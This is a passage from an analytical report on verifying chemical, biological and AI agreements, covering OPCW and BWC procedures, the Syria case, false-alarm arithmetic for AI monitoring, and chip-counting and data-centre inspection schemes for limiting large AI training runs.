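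The recommendations on software suppliers rely on persuasion. The OPCW would keep a list of AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying special attention to those that anyone can use without proving their identity. Staff would tell the suppliers about the Convention and encourage them to manage the risks. Suppliers could, for example, check customers' identities, block requests for prohibited chemicals and test new models for dangerous abilities before release. The group acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so a company that ignored its advice would face no penalty from the organisation.

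Persuasion may work on a company that sells to the drug industry and cares about its reputation, but it will do little about free software that people have already downloaded. A government could make the same checks compulsory for companies on its territory, but the group did not ask governments to do so. The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) records that one subgroup considered guardrails under the Convention for high-risk AI, particularly models that generate new molecules. The final recommendations include no such rules.

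The warning signs the group suggests for national authorities are unusual questions to a synthesis program, anonymous connections for sensitive requests, and rapid work on new precursors. Software suppliers hold much of this information, but the group did not propose requiring them to report it. The signs are also ambiguous, because a drug company exploring a new family of painkillers may make new compounds quickly and keep its reasons secret. The list could help police who already suspect someone, but it would probably produce many false alarms if a supplier applied it to every customer.

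### How member states responded

On 10 March 2026, then Director-General Fernando Arias told the Executive Council that the Scientific Advisory Board still had to adopt the group's report, and that he would then have to endorse it. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), he called the report a relevant document and offered it as a basis for further discussion. The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) lists 18 delegations that spoke about emerging technologies that week, including the United States, China and Russia, but records no decision on the subject.

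By the time the Conference of the States Parties met on 23 November, members' failure to pay about €20 million, a quarter of the year's budget, had become a more urgent problem for the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior of Switzerland. She had asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December, according to *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. The shortfall will make it hard for the OPCW to hire data scientists.

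Britain told the Conference that AI could change the threat from chemical weapons and that it wants the next review conference, in 2028, to reform the verification system substantially, according to the UK Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. The Executive Council had unanimously backed a plan to strengthen the OPCW's capacity to analyse biological toxins. That plan is more concrete than anything the members have agreed on AI, and it could help investigators identify a toxin designed with AI.

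### How often inspectors visit industry

Britain also welcomed a return to 241 routine industry inspections in the 2027 budget. Roughly 5,000 sites are open to these inspections, so the average site would receive one about every

5,000 ÷ 241 ≈ 21 years.

Inspectors focus on sites that handle the most dangerous chemicals, so they less often visit the many plants that make ordinary organic chemicals. A government could more easily hide production of an unlisted agent in one of those plants.

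### Syria

Syria showed what can happen when a government declares only part of its programme. It joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to strike. The OPCW verified the destruction of the chemicals and the 27 production facilities that Syria declared. But OPCW staff kept finding that the declarations did not match other evidence. They have raised 26 issues since 2014 and had resolved only seven by March 2026. The other 19 involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared.

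For a decade the OPCW described the problem but could not make Syria solve it. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council, and the Syrian government still did not cooperate after the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. In July 2025 the Director-General said he had no doubt that the former authorities had continuously tried to mislead his staff (OPCW, 2025).

Access improved only after that government fell in December 2024. Over the next 15 months, OPCW staff visited 20 of the more than 100 locations that may have been involved. They collected about 6,000 documents, and the new authorities handed over boxes containing more than 50,000 pages. Even then, evidence disappeared. In January 2026 a team went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders, which the OPCW had advised Syria to keep in place. Syrian officials told the team that someone had removed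 them in December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July 2026 by adopting a proposal with 66 sponsors, according to the Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). In August, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 chemical munitions.

AI could help staff search the Syrian papers. But the working group's members noted that people could also use it to generate misleading data. A dishonest government's declarations might then contain fewer of the contradictions that exposed Syria.

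### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

Any State Party could have requested a challenge inspection in Syria, but OPCW staff cannot start one themselves. In March 2026, Arias reminded the Council that staff had no authority to act on their own initiative over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan.

A government that requests an inspection takes several risks. It may have to reveal what its intelligence service knows, and perhaps how. If inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim that they have cleared it, and the Council can consider making the accuser pay for the inspection if the request was abusive. The accused may also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser's own defence laboratories. Governments have usually preferred less drastic methods. After the Novichok attack of 2018, for example, Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples instead of requesting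 an inspection in Russia. The United States has accused Russia and Iran of breaching the Convention for years without requesting an inspection.

The OPCW still prepares for these inspections, and its staff's readiness was on the Council's agenda in July 2025 (OPCW, 2025). Supporters can argue that the threat of an inspection deters violations even if no inspection takes place. That is hard to test, and the threat becomes less convincing each time a government makes a grave accusation without requesting an inspection.

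### A suspected design programme

Suppose an informant tells State A that a military institute in State B is using AI to design a nerve agent not listed in the Schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that the institute's chemists may already have made a few grams. Both states are parties to the Convention.

State A can begin by asking B directly. Article IX of the Convention gives B ten days to answer. B will probably reply that the institute is studying antidotes, which the Convention allows.

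State A can then ask the Executive Council to obtain clarification from State B. The Council must forward the request within 24 hours, and B again has ten days to answer. If the answer is inadequate, A can ask for more, and the Council can have a group of experts examine the information.

Five European governments used this procedure in March 2026 to question Russia about the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. They had concluded that he was poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin that was first found in a frog and is not on the Schedules. The Council's chairperson forwarded their questions to Russia the same day, and the Council agreed to keep the matter under review. Three African states had used the procedure in 2025 to question Sudan about alleged chemical attacks. Sudan answered, but in November 2026 Britain was still calling on Sudan to complete its own investigation.

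State A does not have to try these steps first. It can request a challenge inspection at once, if it can name a location and explain its concern. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which would take the votes of 31 of its 41 members. B must receive at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. It can then dispute the boundary of the site, and it need not let the team inside until 108 hours after its arrival. With the minimum notice, B has up to

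12 + 108 = 120 hours,

or five days, to prepare. Inspectors can check goods vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, but they cannot search people on foot, and a technician could delete a model in minutes. Once inside, the team has 84 hours unless B agrees to more.

In the laboratory, inspectors could look for the ingredients of a nerve agent, waste from making one, records of animal tests, and equipment for filling munitions. They could also interview staff and take samples. But the Verification Annex allows B to limit the analysis to chemicals on the Schedules and their breakdown products, so the test could miss the agent that A suspects.

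The Annex also lets B protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. B may remove sensitive papers, cover its computers and log them off. Inspectors have no express right to copy a disk or run an AI model themselves. If B refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer A's concern in another way. For example, it might let one inspector read files that B selects.

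If a private company ran the model, B could also take account of its constitutional limits on searches, and might need a warrant. If the institute had rented a server in a third country, A would need a separate inspection there.

A file of toxic molecules, like the list that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals generated, would not by itself show that someone intended to make chemical weapons. Stronger evidence would be instructions to choose molecules that last in storage or escape detection, together with a plan to make far more than an antidote laboratory needs.

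The inspectors would report what they found, and the Council would decide whether B had broken the Convention. That decision needs the votes of two thirds of all Council members, or 28, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If the inspectors had seen only a clean laboratory and blank screens, A would be unlikely to get 28 votes. A might do better to wait until B started production, when there would be more to find, but B might then finish the weapon before the inspectors arrived.

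## The Biological Weapons Convention: science advice, verification and AI

Unlike the OPCW, the BWC has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of making biological weapons can ask questions and complain, but the Convention gives nobody the right to enter the laboratory. Its members have spent four years negotiating ways to strengthen it, including a permanent system of scientific advice that could follow developments in AI. The United States has also offered to build an AI system to check compliance.

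### Why the BWC has no inspectors

When the BWC was drafted, many governments saw little military use for biological weapons, which made a ban without inspections easier to accept. President Richard Nixon had already renounced the American programme in November 1969. Revelations about the Soviet programme and suspicions about the Iraqi one changed many minds, and in January 1995 States Parties began to negotiate a verification protocol.

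The protocol would have created an organisation similar to the OPCW. States would have declared their most relevant sites, such as high-security laboratories and vaccine plants, and international staff would have visited some of them. A State Party could also have requested an investigation of a suspected breach. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages.

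The United States rejected the protocol on 25 July 2001 and said further changes would not help. American officials argued that visits would not detect cheating, because weapons work can look like ordinary research. They also feared that visitors would learn secrets about American biodefence and the drug industry, and that the protocol would weaken export controls.

The first objection has some merit, since staff can clean a fermentation tank before visitors arrive. But a false declaration would at least have given other governments something specific to challenge. The worry about trade secrets is weaker, because chemical companies once had similar fears but now accept OPCW inspections under rules that protect confidential information. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. The review conference adjourned for a year, and the protocol talks never resumed.

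The treaty offers two ways to raise a suspicion. Article V commits States Parties to consult one another about problems, and any of them can ask for a formal meeting. They have held two such meetings. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft, and the officials who reviewed the evidence could not reach a definite conclusion. In 2022 Russia complained about American work with laboratories in Ukraine, and that meeting also ended without an agreed finding.

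Article VI lets a State Party complain to the UN Security Council, which can investigate. Russia complained in October 2022 and proposed a commission of inquiry. Only Russia and China voted for it, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. Even a well-founded complaint could fail, because any permanent member can veto an investigation of itself or an ally. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate the use of a biological weapon under a separate arrangement, but it does not cover the development of weapons.

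### The working group of 2022

The 2022 review conference set up a working group to strengthen the Convention. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) lists the group's seven topics: cooperation and assistance, developments in science and technology, confidence-building and transparency, compliance and verification, national implementation, help for a state that suffers an attack, and the Convention's organisation and finances. The group decides by consensus. The conference gave it 60 working days over four years and encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025.

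It missed that date. The States Parties' annual meeting in December 2025 was due to last three days, but Russia blocked the agenda and the delegates met for only one, as The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* recounts. The working group received three more weeks in 2026.

The conference also asked the group to design two permanent mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for cooperation. The cooperation mechanism is based on Article X, under which States Parties help each other to use biology for peaceful purposes. It would have a small steering group to oversee it, a wider advisory group, and a fund to pay for projects. India recalled in August that all members were originally meant to make compulsory contributions to the fund, and that its supporters had accepted voluntary contributions to help reach consensus.

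Delegates treat the two mechanisms as a package, and drafters reorder paragraphs so that the two texts match. This gives developing countries a reason to support science advice, but a dispute about money or export licences can also delay any work on AI. AI may become harder to separate from these disputes. If a government restricted foreign access to a powerful biology model, countries that wanted it for vaccine research could complain that this breached the spirit of Article X.

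### How the science mechanism would work

The draft would create a Review Group, open to experts from every State Party, to discuss new science and report to governments each year. A smaller Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would do more of the detailed work, and States Parties' fixed contributions would fund it. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board also has 25 members, who serve in a personal capacity and not as government representatives. The BWC's experts are meant to do the same.

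The mechanism could also set up temporary working groups on particular subjects. A new group would normally need 60 days' notice for its first meeting, or less if its members agreed. In February 2026 delegates were still arguing over who could create a group. Some wanted to leave this to the review conference. The draft also let the mechanism's chair propose a group in writing, and the group would go ahead unless a State Party objected.

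If a company released a model much better than its predecessors at designing viruses, the chair could propose a working group on it. Virologists and machine-learning specialists could start within about two months, and governments might have a report within the year. Under the other approach, the experts could wait up to five years to start. But a single objection could stop the faster procedure. The experts would also have no right to test the company's model, so they would depend on published work and whatever developers chose to share. Outside research could help. According to UNIDIR, RAND is already grading AI tools for biology, such as protein-design programs, by the risk they pose.

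Delegates also disagreed about how the experts should report. Some wanted every report to have consensus, although many of them accepted that a report could set out conflicting views. Setting out conflicting views would suit AI better, because specialists disagree about how much current models help a weapon maker. If every expert had to accept every sentence, a report might contain very little.

### The trial run in Trieste

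Scientists have already rehearsed the mechanism on the topic of AI. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of scientific academies, held a meeting with the US National Academies in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024, which it describes in *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*. A larger online meeting in November 2023 had narrowed the questions, as the open body would in the real mechanism. In Trieste, 38 people from 32 countries heard three briefings, discussed in two groups how AI could help or harm security and cooperation, and accepted a joint report.

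They thought protein design was the most immediately relevant to the BWC, because someone could use it to create toxins or infectious proteins. They knew of no reported attempt to develop a weapon with AI. For further work, they suggested a temporary working group and a primer explaining to diplomats what AI tools can do with biological data.

One of their findings is already out of date. The report listed as a limitation that protein-design tools did not scale up to more complex things such as viruses. Nineteen months later, scientists announced working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, with complete genomes generated by AI. The participants had warned that such limits might not last. This is a good argument for annual reports, since the next review conference after Trieste was three years away.

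It is encouraging that scientists whose governments often clash in Geneva could work together in the exercise. A researcher from the Pasteur Institute of Iran helped to write the report alongside a science adviser from an American national laboratory. But the organisers chose the participants, and the report made no recommendations, so nobody had to accept advice that would cost a government money or embarrass it.

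The Trieste group also worried that AI could distract governments from older and more likely threats. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) similarly argues that new measures must cover the full range of threats, including those to agriculture and equipment as well as those involving AI. A general science mechanism addresses this concern better than a body only for AI would.

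### What still divides the States Parties

At the end of the August 2026 session, the BWC's support unit calculated that delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft, according to CBW Events. This includes text accepted only in informal talks, which delegations may later reject, as several did in the full meeting on the first day of the session. The percentage is also a poor measure of how near the group is to an agreement, because a single sentence on who may take decisions can matter more than ten pages of procedure.

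That question was still open. Some states want to let the annual meeting take decisions and oversee the new mechanisms, while others would leave this to the review conference. Delegates also disagreed over whether the new bodies should work by consensus. These are probably the most important disputes for AI, because a committee that needs permission from a five-yearly conference or from every government will react slowly.

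The longest-running argument was about trade. Countries that import biological equipment want to be able to challenge sanctions and refused export licences, while exporters want to keep the final say over what they sell. In August delegates accepted a paragraph on restrictions by basing it on what earlier review conferences had said, but they left part of it unresolved.

The United States objected to letting the fund for cooperation receive money from donors that are not States Parties, such as the European Union. The Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to pay on its own if the EU could not contribute.

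Delegates agree that the 2027 review conference should set up another group, open to all members, on compliance and verification. They argued about whether its task should include "possible legally-binding measures". Some governments say verification cannot work without legal obligations, while others see value in adding voluntary steps. In February the United States wanted the group to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require their destruction. Many others wanted a wider scope, in some cases including cooperation under Article X. By the end of August delegates had settled most of this text with wording taken from Article I.

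CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. Their ministers met a week before the August session and promised to cooperate more closely on the BWC, among other subjects. The United States was also an obstacle, because it alone declined to join a consensus on wording about the geographical and gender balance of the scientific experts.

The working group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. The States Parties' annual meeting follows from 14 to 16 December and will choose the dates of the 2027 review conference. Ambassador Meyer, the group's chair, wants decisions that the conference can put into effect at once, because otherwise some might have to wait for the following conference in 2032.

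Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to talk privately about working through the Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead. It could provide a basis for investigating attacks and for scientific advice on how to do so. But it would be a poor substitute for the convention in work on AI, because it bans the use of biological weapons and does not cover designing or making them.

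### President Trump's offer

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would take charge of enforcing the BWC. He promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", according to the transcript in The Trench. He linked the plan to the COVID-19 pandemic, which he blamed on reckless experiments abroad. The promise was surprising because the United States had resisted verification proposals since 2001.

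The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the White House and State Department published no plan to go with it. The Trench, a blog by a specialist who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, reports that the United States also submitted no paper to the working group that December. Instead, the US government held a lunchtime event on 15 December, where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno listed ways AI could help, including filling in and improving the reports that states exchange, flagging worrying research, monitoring supply chains and screening DNA orders. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI.

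The State Department organised a second event in Geneva on 12 February 2026, where people from industry discussed how AI could improve the BWC, according to the UN disarmament office, UNODA. Neither event produced a design for a verification system. The White House may also lack the staff to develop one. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, which summarises a *Washington Post* report from August 2026, says the White House biosecurity team had about 30 people at the end of the Biden presidency and is now only a small group, some of them part-time or borrowed from other agencies.

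*For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that Russia quickly called the proposal "brilliant". The praise did not commit Russia to anything, and less than three months later Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting.

Fluegel thinks diplomats should worry less about the technical details and treat the speech as a rare sign of interest from an American president. They could, for example, ask the United States to supply poorer countries with AI tools for medical research and for their BWC reports. Trump could present this as a success for American technology, and other members would get help they have wanted for years. The plan was reasonable in December 2025, but Fluegel also warned that the opportunity might not last, and events since then support his warning more than his optimism.

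Somebody would have to run the system, choose its data and answer governments that disputed its results. An international staff is the obvious candidate, but in September 2026 the United States opposed any global body to regulate AI. Russia, China and Iran would have little reason to trust a system run from Washington, though it would suit the United States better.

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls the demand for an international agreement to control the use of AI in making biological weapons "disconnected from reality". He is criticizing limits on AI. Using AI to help check compliance with a ban that states have already accepted is a more modest idea, and part of it could start without a new treaty.

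### Declarations, trade data and open sources

AI could help first with the annual reports that States Parties exchange as confidence-building measures. Smith and colleagues found that 136 of the 189 States Parties had sent at least one since 2020, but only 60 had done so every year and 35 had never sent one. They attribute the gaps more to a shortage of staff than to political resistance. The information is spread across the ministries of health, agriculture and defence, among others, and arrives in Geneva as scanned forms, electronic templates and free text.

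A language model could collect the facts for an official to check, or detect when a laboratory listed in last year's report is missing from this year's. It could also put old reports into a table so that analysts can compare them. No government is known to have used AI for these reports yet, but customs and financial authorities use it for similar work.

Outsiders would see much less than governments. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* cites a count of 113 reports, of which 74 were restricted. The public can therefore read

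113 − 74 = 39

reports, from about a fifth of the States Parties. A system run by the States Parties themselves could use the restricted ones too, though some governments might stop reporting if they knew that a machine would search their answers for mistakes.

The reports may also leave out the most important facts. UNIDIR describes a test by King's College London and VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification. They mapped hypothetical routes from obtaining an agent to making a weapon, listed the signs that each step might leave, and checked which of those signs the existing reports would reveal. The reports missed some practical details, so reading them faster would not be enough.

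Analysts would have to add other sources, such as trade records, patents, scientific papers and public contracts. Georgetown Security Studies Review gives two examples of what software might detect: a sudden change in an institute's purchases, and a sharp fall in publications from a laboratory that used to publish often. Either could mean that work had become secret, but it could also mean that the laboratory had won a vaccine contract or that its leading scientist had retired.

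### Why most alarms would be false

Weapons programmes are rare, so even an accurate system would mostly accuse the innocent. As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 laboratories and plants could do weapons work and that five of them are doing it in secret. An AI system flags 80 per cent of the guilty sites and only 2 per cent of the innocent ones. It finds four of the five, but it also flags

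9,995 × 0.02 ≈ 200

innocent sites. The chance that a flagged site is guilty is therefore

4 ÷ (4 + 200) ≈ 2 per cent.

The system is still useful because analysts now have 204 sites to study instead of 10,000. But 98 per cent of its flags are wrong, so no government could fairly accuse another on the basis of one. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to 0.04 per cent.

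Nobody could measure these rates well for a real system. Developers would need data on many confirmed weapons programmes to train and test it, but only a handful have been confirmed, most of them decades old. A government with a secret programme would also try to make its work look normal. The Trieste group noted that AI could help to hide illicit work, and someone could plant false papers or records for the system to find.

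The errors would also be unevenly spread. Georgetown Security Studies Review points out that the system would flag open countries more often, because they publish more for it to examine. A secretive state might attract no attention. If the first list of suspects consisted mostly of laboratories in Europe and North America, the governments most willing to share information might share less.

### An alert without access

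Suppose one of the 204 flagged sites has bought larger fermentation tanks and stopped publishing on a dangerous bacterium. Its government says the site is making a cattle vaccine. Other states can ask for details under Article V, but the same tanks and bacteria could be used to make a vaccine or a weapon. The experts in Trieste expected that AI monitoring would probably not reveal intent and that someone would need to follow up with questions. If the BWC had inspectors, they could look for equipment that fills munitions, take samples and talk to the staff.

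Iraq is an example of how much on-site access helps inspectors. In the 1990s, UN inspectors learned from trade records that Iraq had imported roughly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq could not account for much of the material, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological agents. The records were decisive, but the inspectors could also compare them with what they found on site and demand new explanations. Even so, they needed four years, and they had these powers only because the Security Council imposed inspections on Iraq after it lost a war.

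The VERIBIO project aims to make access easier to accept. Two universities in Hamburg are developing an AI model that learns the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process. UNIDIR reports that the model could detect a switch to a harmful strain while protecting the company's secrets. The work is at an early stage, and the equipment would have to be inside the plant, so it could check only sites where the government and the owner had allowed it.

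Smith and colleagues see another danger in starting with the software. The BWC has no body that could examine an AI system's findings and no procedure for disputing them, so governments might argue about the system as well as about the suspected weapons. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests a one-year voluntary trial that would use only reports and public information. The government in question would receive any concern, with the reasons for it, and have time to reply in writing before anyone turned to Article V. The trial could show whether AI makes the reports more complete and leads to better questions, but not whether the system finds secret programmes, because the organisers could not check the sites it had cleared.

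## Applying safeguards and inspections to AI developers and data centres

The most detailed proposals for checking an AI agreement treat computer chips much as nuclear safeguards treat uranium and plutonium. They mainly address wider AI risk and rest on four premises: advanced AI needs scarce chips; inspectors can count the chips and find the buildings that hold them; they can check what the chips are doing; and they can discover a violation early enough for governments to stop it. If any of these is false, someone could train a prohibited model before anyone intervened.

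### Few companies make the chips

The first premise has strong support. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies can make the chips used for advanced AI, of which GPUs are the most common kind. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies supply the memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from a handful of factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for such chips would be too large and complex for anyone to build in secret today. Governments have hidden uranium enrichment plants, so in this respect chips are easier to control than nuclear material.

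The best objection is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls by two thirds every year. A project that needs 30,000 chips now would need 10,000 next year and about 1,100 in three years. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink like this. Training methods that tolerate slow connections between chips could also let developers use ordinary gaming chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

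Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, accept that nobody could enforce a fixed limit on compute forever. They think inspections should concentrate on the newest and largest models, so that governments can prepare defences before the same abilities reach everyone else. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would go further by restricting research that makes AI more efficient. Its agency could interview researchers and track where they work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research. Such checks would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and the IAEA has no comparable power over nuclear physicists.

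### Counting chips and finding data centres

Analysts measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one Nvidia H100 chip. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, so a register could cover most of the world's AI computing power by starting with these five companies. But most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI notes in *AI Chip Owners*, so inspectors would need records from both the company that rents out the chips and the one that trains the model.

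Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could match 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a company. The other 4.5 million are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to identify the owners of many of them, but they expect roughly a million to remain without a known owner.

Smuggling accounts for some of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 per H100, the 2025 price implied by the draft treaty, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 of them. This is only a rough guide, because servers contain other expensive parts and customs offices make mistakes. But a register that relied on governments' export figures could miss a very large number of chips.

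Outsiders can find large data centres partly by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s use about 10 megawatts of electricity and need cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of that size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones in the sample. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

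By September 2026 the database described in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI had used satellite images and building permits, and had no right to enter any of the sites. This is good evidence that an inspectorate could find most large sites, but few of the owners had tried to hide them, and the worst failures of nuclear inspections involved undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government tried to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, others could not rule out its existence. The government might also put the chips under the sea, although, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether this would work at the scale needed to train the most advanced models.

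### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a developer wants to carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's maximum. The developer needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

If governments have declared 3 million chips between them, this is about 1 per cent of the declared stock. An inspectorate that estimated the stock from sales figures could easily be wrong by that much, and the error would hide the whole run. The calculation for plutonium in a reprocessing plant gives an even worse result. With a standard deviation of 1 per cent, or 30,000 chips, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect is

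2 × 1.65 × 30,000 = 99,000 chips,

enough for three such runs.

Inspectors can do much better by checking individual chips, because a chip can carry a serial number and plutonium dissolved in acid cannot. They would not have to check all 3 million. If 1 per cent of the registered chips are missing, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes none of the missing ones is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent.

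Checking 300 chips would therefore give a 95 per cent chance of discovering that some were missing. The inspectors would have to draw the sample from every site and check that nobody had put a false number on another chip. They would also need a rule for broken chips, because an operator could otherwise report 29,000 working chips as scrap. Under the draft treaty, a broken chip counts as working until the agency has certified its destruction.

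A random sample cannot reveal chips that were never registered, or registered chips that are in the right place but used for prohibited work. A developer who wanted to cheat would probably use one of these methods.

The real stock is larger than in this example, so the run would use a smaller share of it, about 0.2 per cent if the stock were 15 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI alone had access to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, a rate that would provide enough chips for the run every 35 hours.

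The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would occupy 145,000 of these chips for 100 days, or about 1 per cent of the 15 million. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter about 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continue, the largest runs will take a growing share of the world's chips and become harder to hide. But a run of 10²⁶ operations will take a shrinking share and become easier to hide, which is a problem for any treaty that sets a fixed limit.

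Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above a set size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table applies the same arithmetic to each limit, assuming that a chip and its supporting equipment use about 1 kilowatt.

| Size of training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | What outsiders might see if all the chips were on one site |
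|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 290 | 0.3 megawatts | A few containers or part of an ordinary building |
| 10²⁵ operations | 2,900 | 3 megawatts | Cooling that looks much like that of other commercial buildings |
| 10²⁶ operations | 29,000 | 29 megawatts | A data centre that satellites would probably detect, unless someone hid it |
| 10²⁷ operations | 290,000 | 290 megawatts | A very large site that would be difficult to hide |

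Someone could also divide the 29,000 chips among three sites, each below 10 megawatts. Slow connections between the sites would make training less efficient, but better methods are reducing that loss. The second premise is therefore sound for training runs near 10²⁷ operations but weak for runs near 10²⁴. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* sets its limit at 10²⁴, so it would depend heavily on tracking chips from the factory and on people reporting hidden chips.

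### From nuclear safeguards to chip safeguards

Each step of nuclear safeguards has an equivalent for chips. Most of the details in the last column come from the draft treaty.

| Step | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The state reports its material and facilities | The state registers the location, type and serial number of its chips within 120 days, and updates the register every 90 days |
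| Stock count | Inspectors count items and measure liquids and powders | Inspectors check serial numbers and follow new chips from the factory to the data centre |
| Seals and monitoring | Seals, cameras and radiation detectors | Seals on server cabinets, cameras, and meters for power and network traffic |
| Inspection | Regular visits, and special inspections if something looks wrong | Continuous checks on site, and access to a suspected site within 24 hours |
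| Search for undeclared sites | Satellite images, trade records, environmental samples and intelligence | Satellite images, electricity and customs records, intelligence and whistleblowers |

States would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, so that the agency could watch the move. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, whereas the OPCW has never carried out a challenge inspection.

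Some of the tools would work less well in data centres than in nuclear plants. A container of plutonium can stay sealed for years, but data centre technicians often open cabinets to replace faulty parts. Inspectors would have to renew the seals each time or rely more on cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests pointing the cameras at the chips to show whether anyone has added, removed or rewired them. Chips also give off no radiation, so a detector at the gate could not tell an AI chip from other electronics.

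The cost of inspections may be manageable. In 2023, Baker roughly estimated that inspections under rules covering only large-scale training would cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less. But his estimate assumed chips with built-in features that help inspectors, and the number of large data centres has grown quickly since then.

### Checking what the chips compute

The third premise is the least secure. Fuel for most nuclear power stations is not enriched enough for a bomb, and enriching it further takes special machines. But a chip used to answer customers' questions can be switched to training a model a moment later, without any visible change. Inspectors also could not treat every busy data centre as suspicious, because most chips are used for lawful work. OpenAI, for example, uses its compute to serve around a billion people.

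Baker and colleagues adapted a framework used by the IAEA so that it applies to AI compute. Inspectors would check that declared work took place and followed the rules, then look for undeclared work on known chips and for hidden chips. Someone trying to cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as the weakest of them.

In one version, the operator of a data centre declares every large job its chips have done and keeps the code, the data and copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Computers that both sides trust then repeat a randomly chosen part of the training, and should get nearly the same weights if the declaration is true. Inspectors also meter the chips' electricity use to estimate how much computing took place. At a site with 300,000 chips, if the declared jobs account for only 90 per cent of that computing, the missing tenth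 is the amount 30,000 chips could do, which is enough for the training run in the example.

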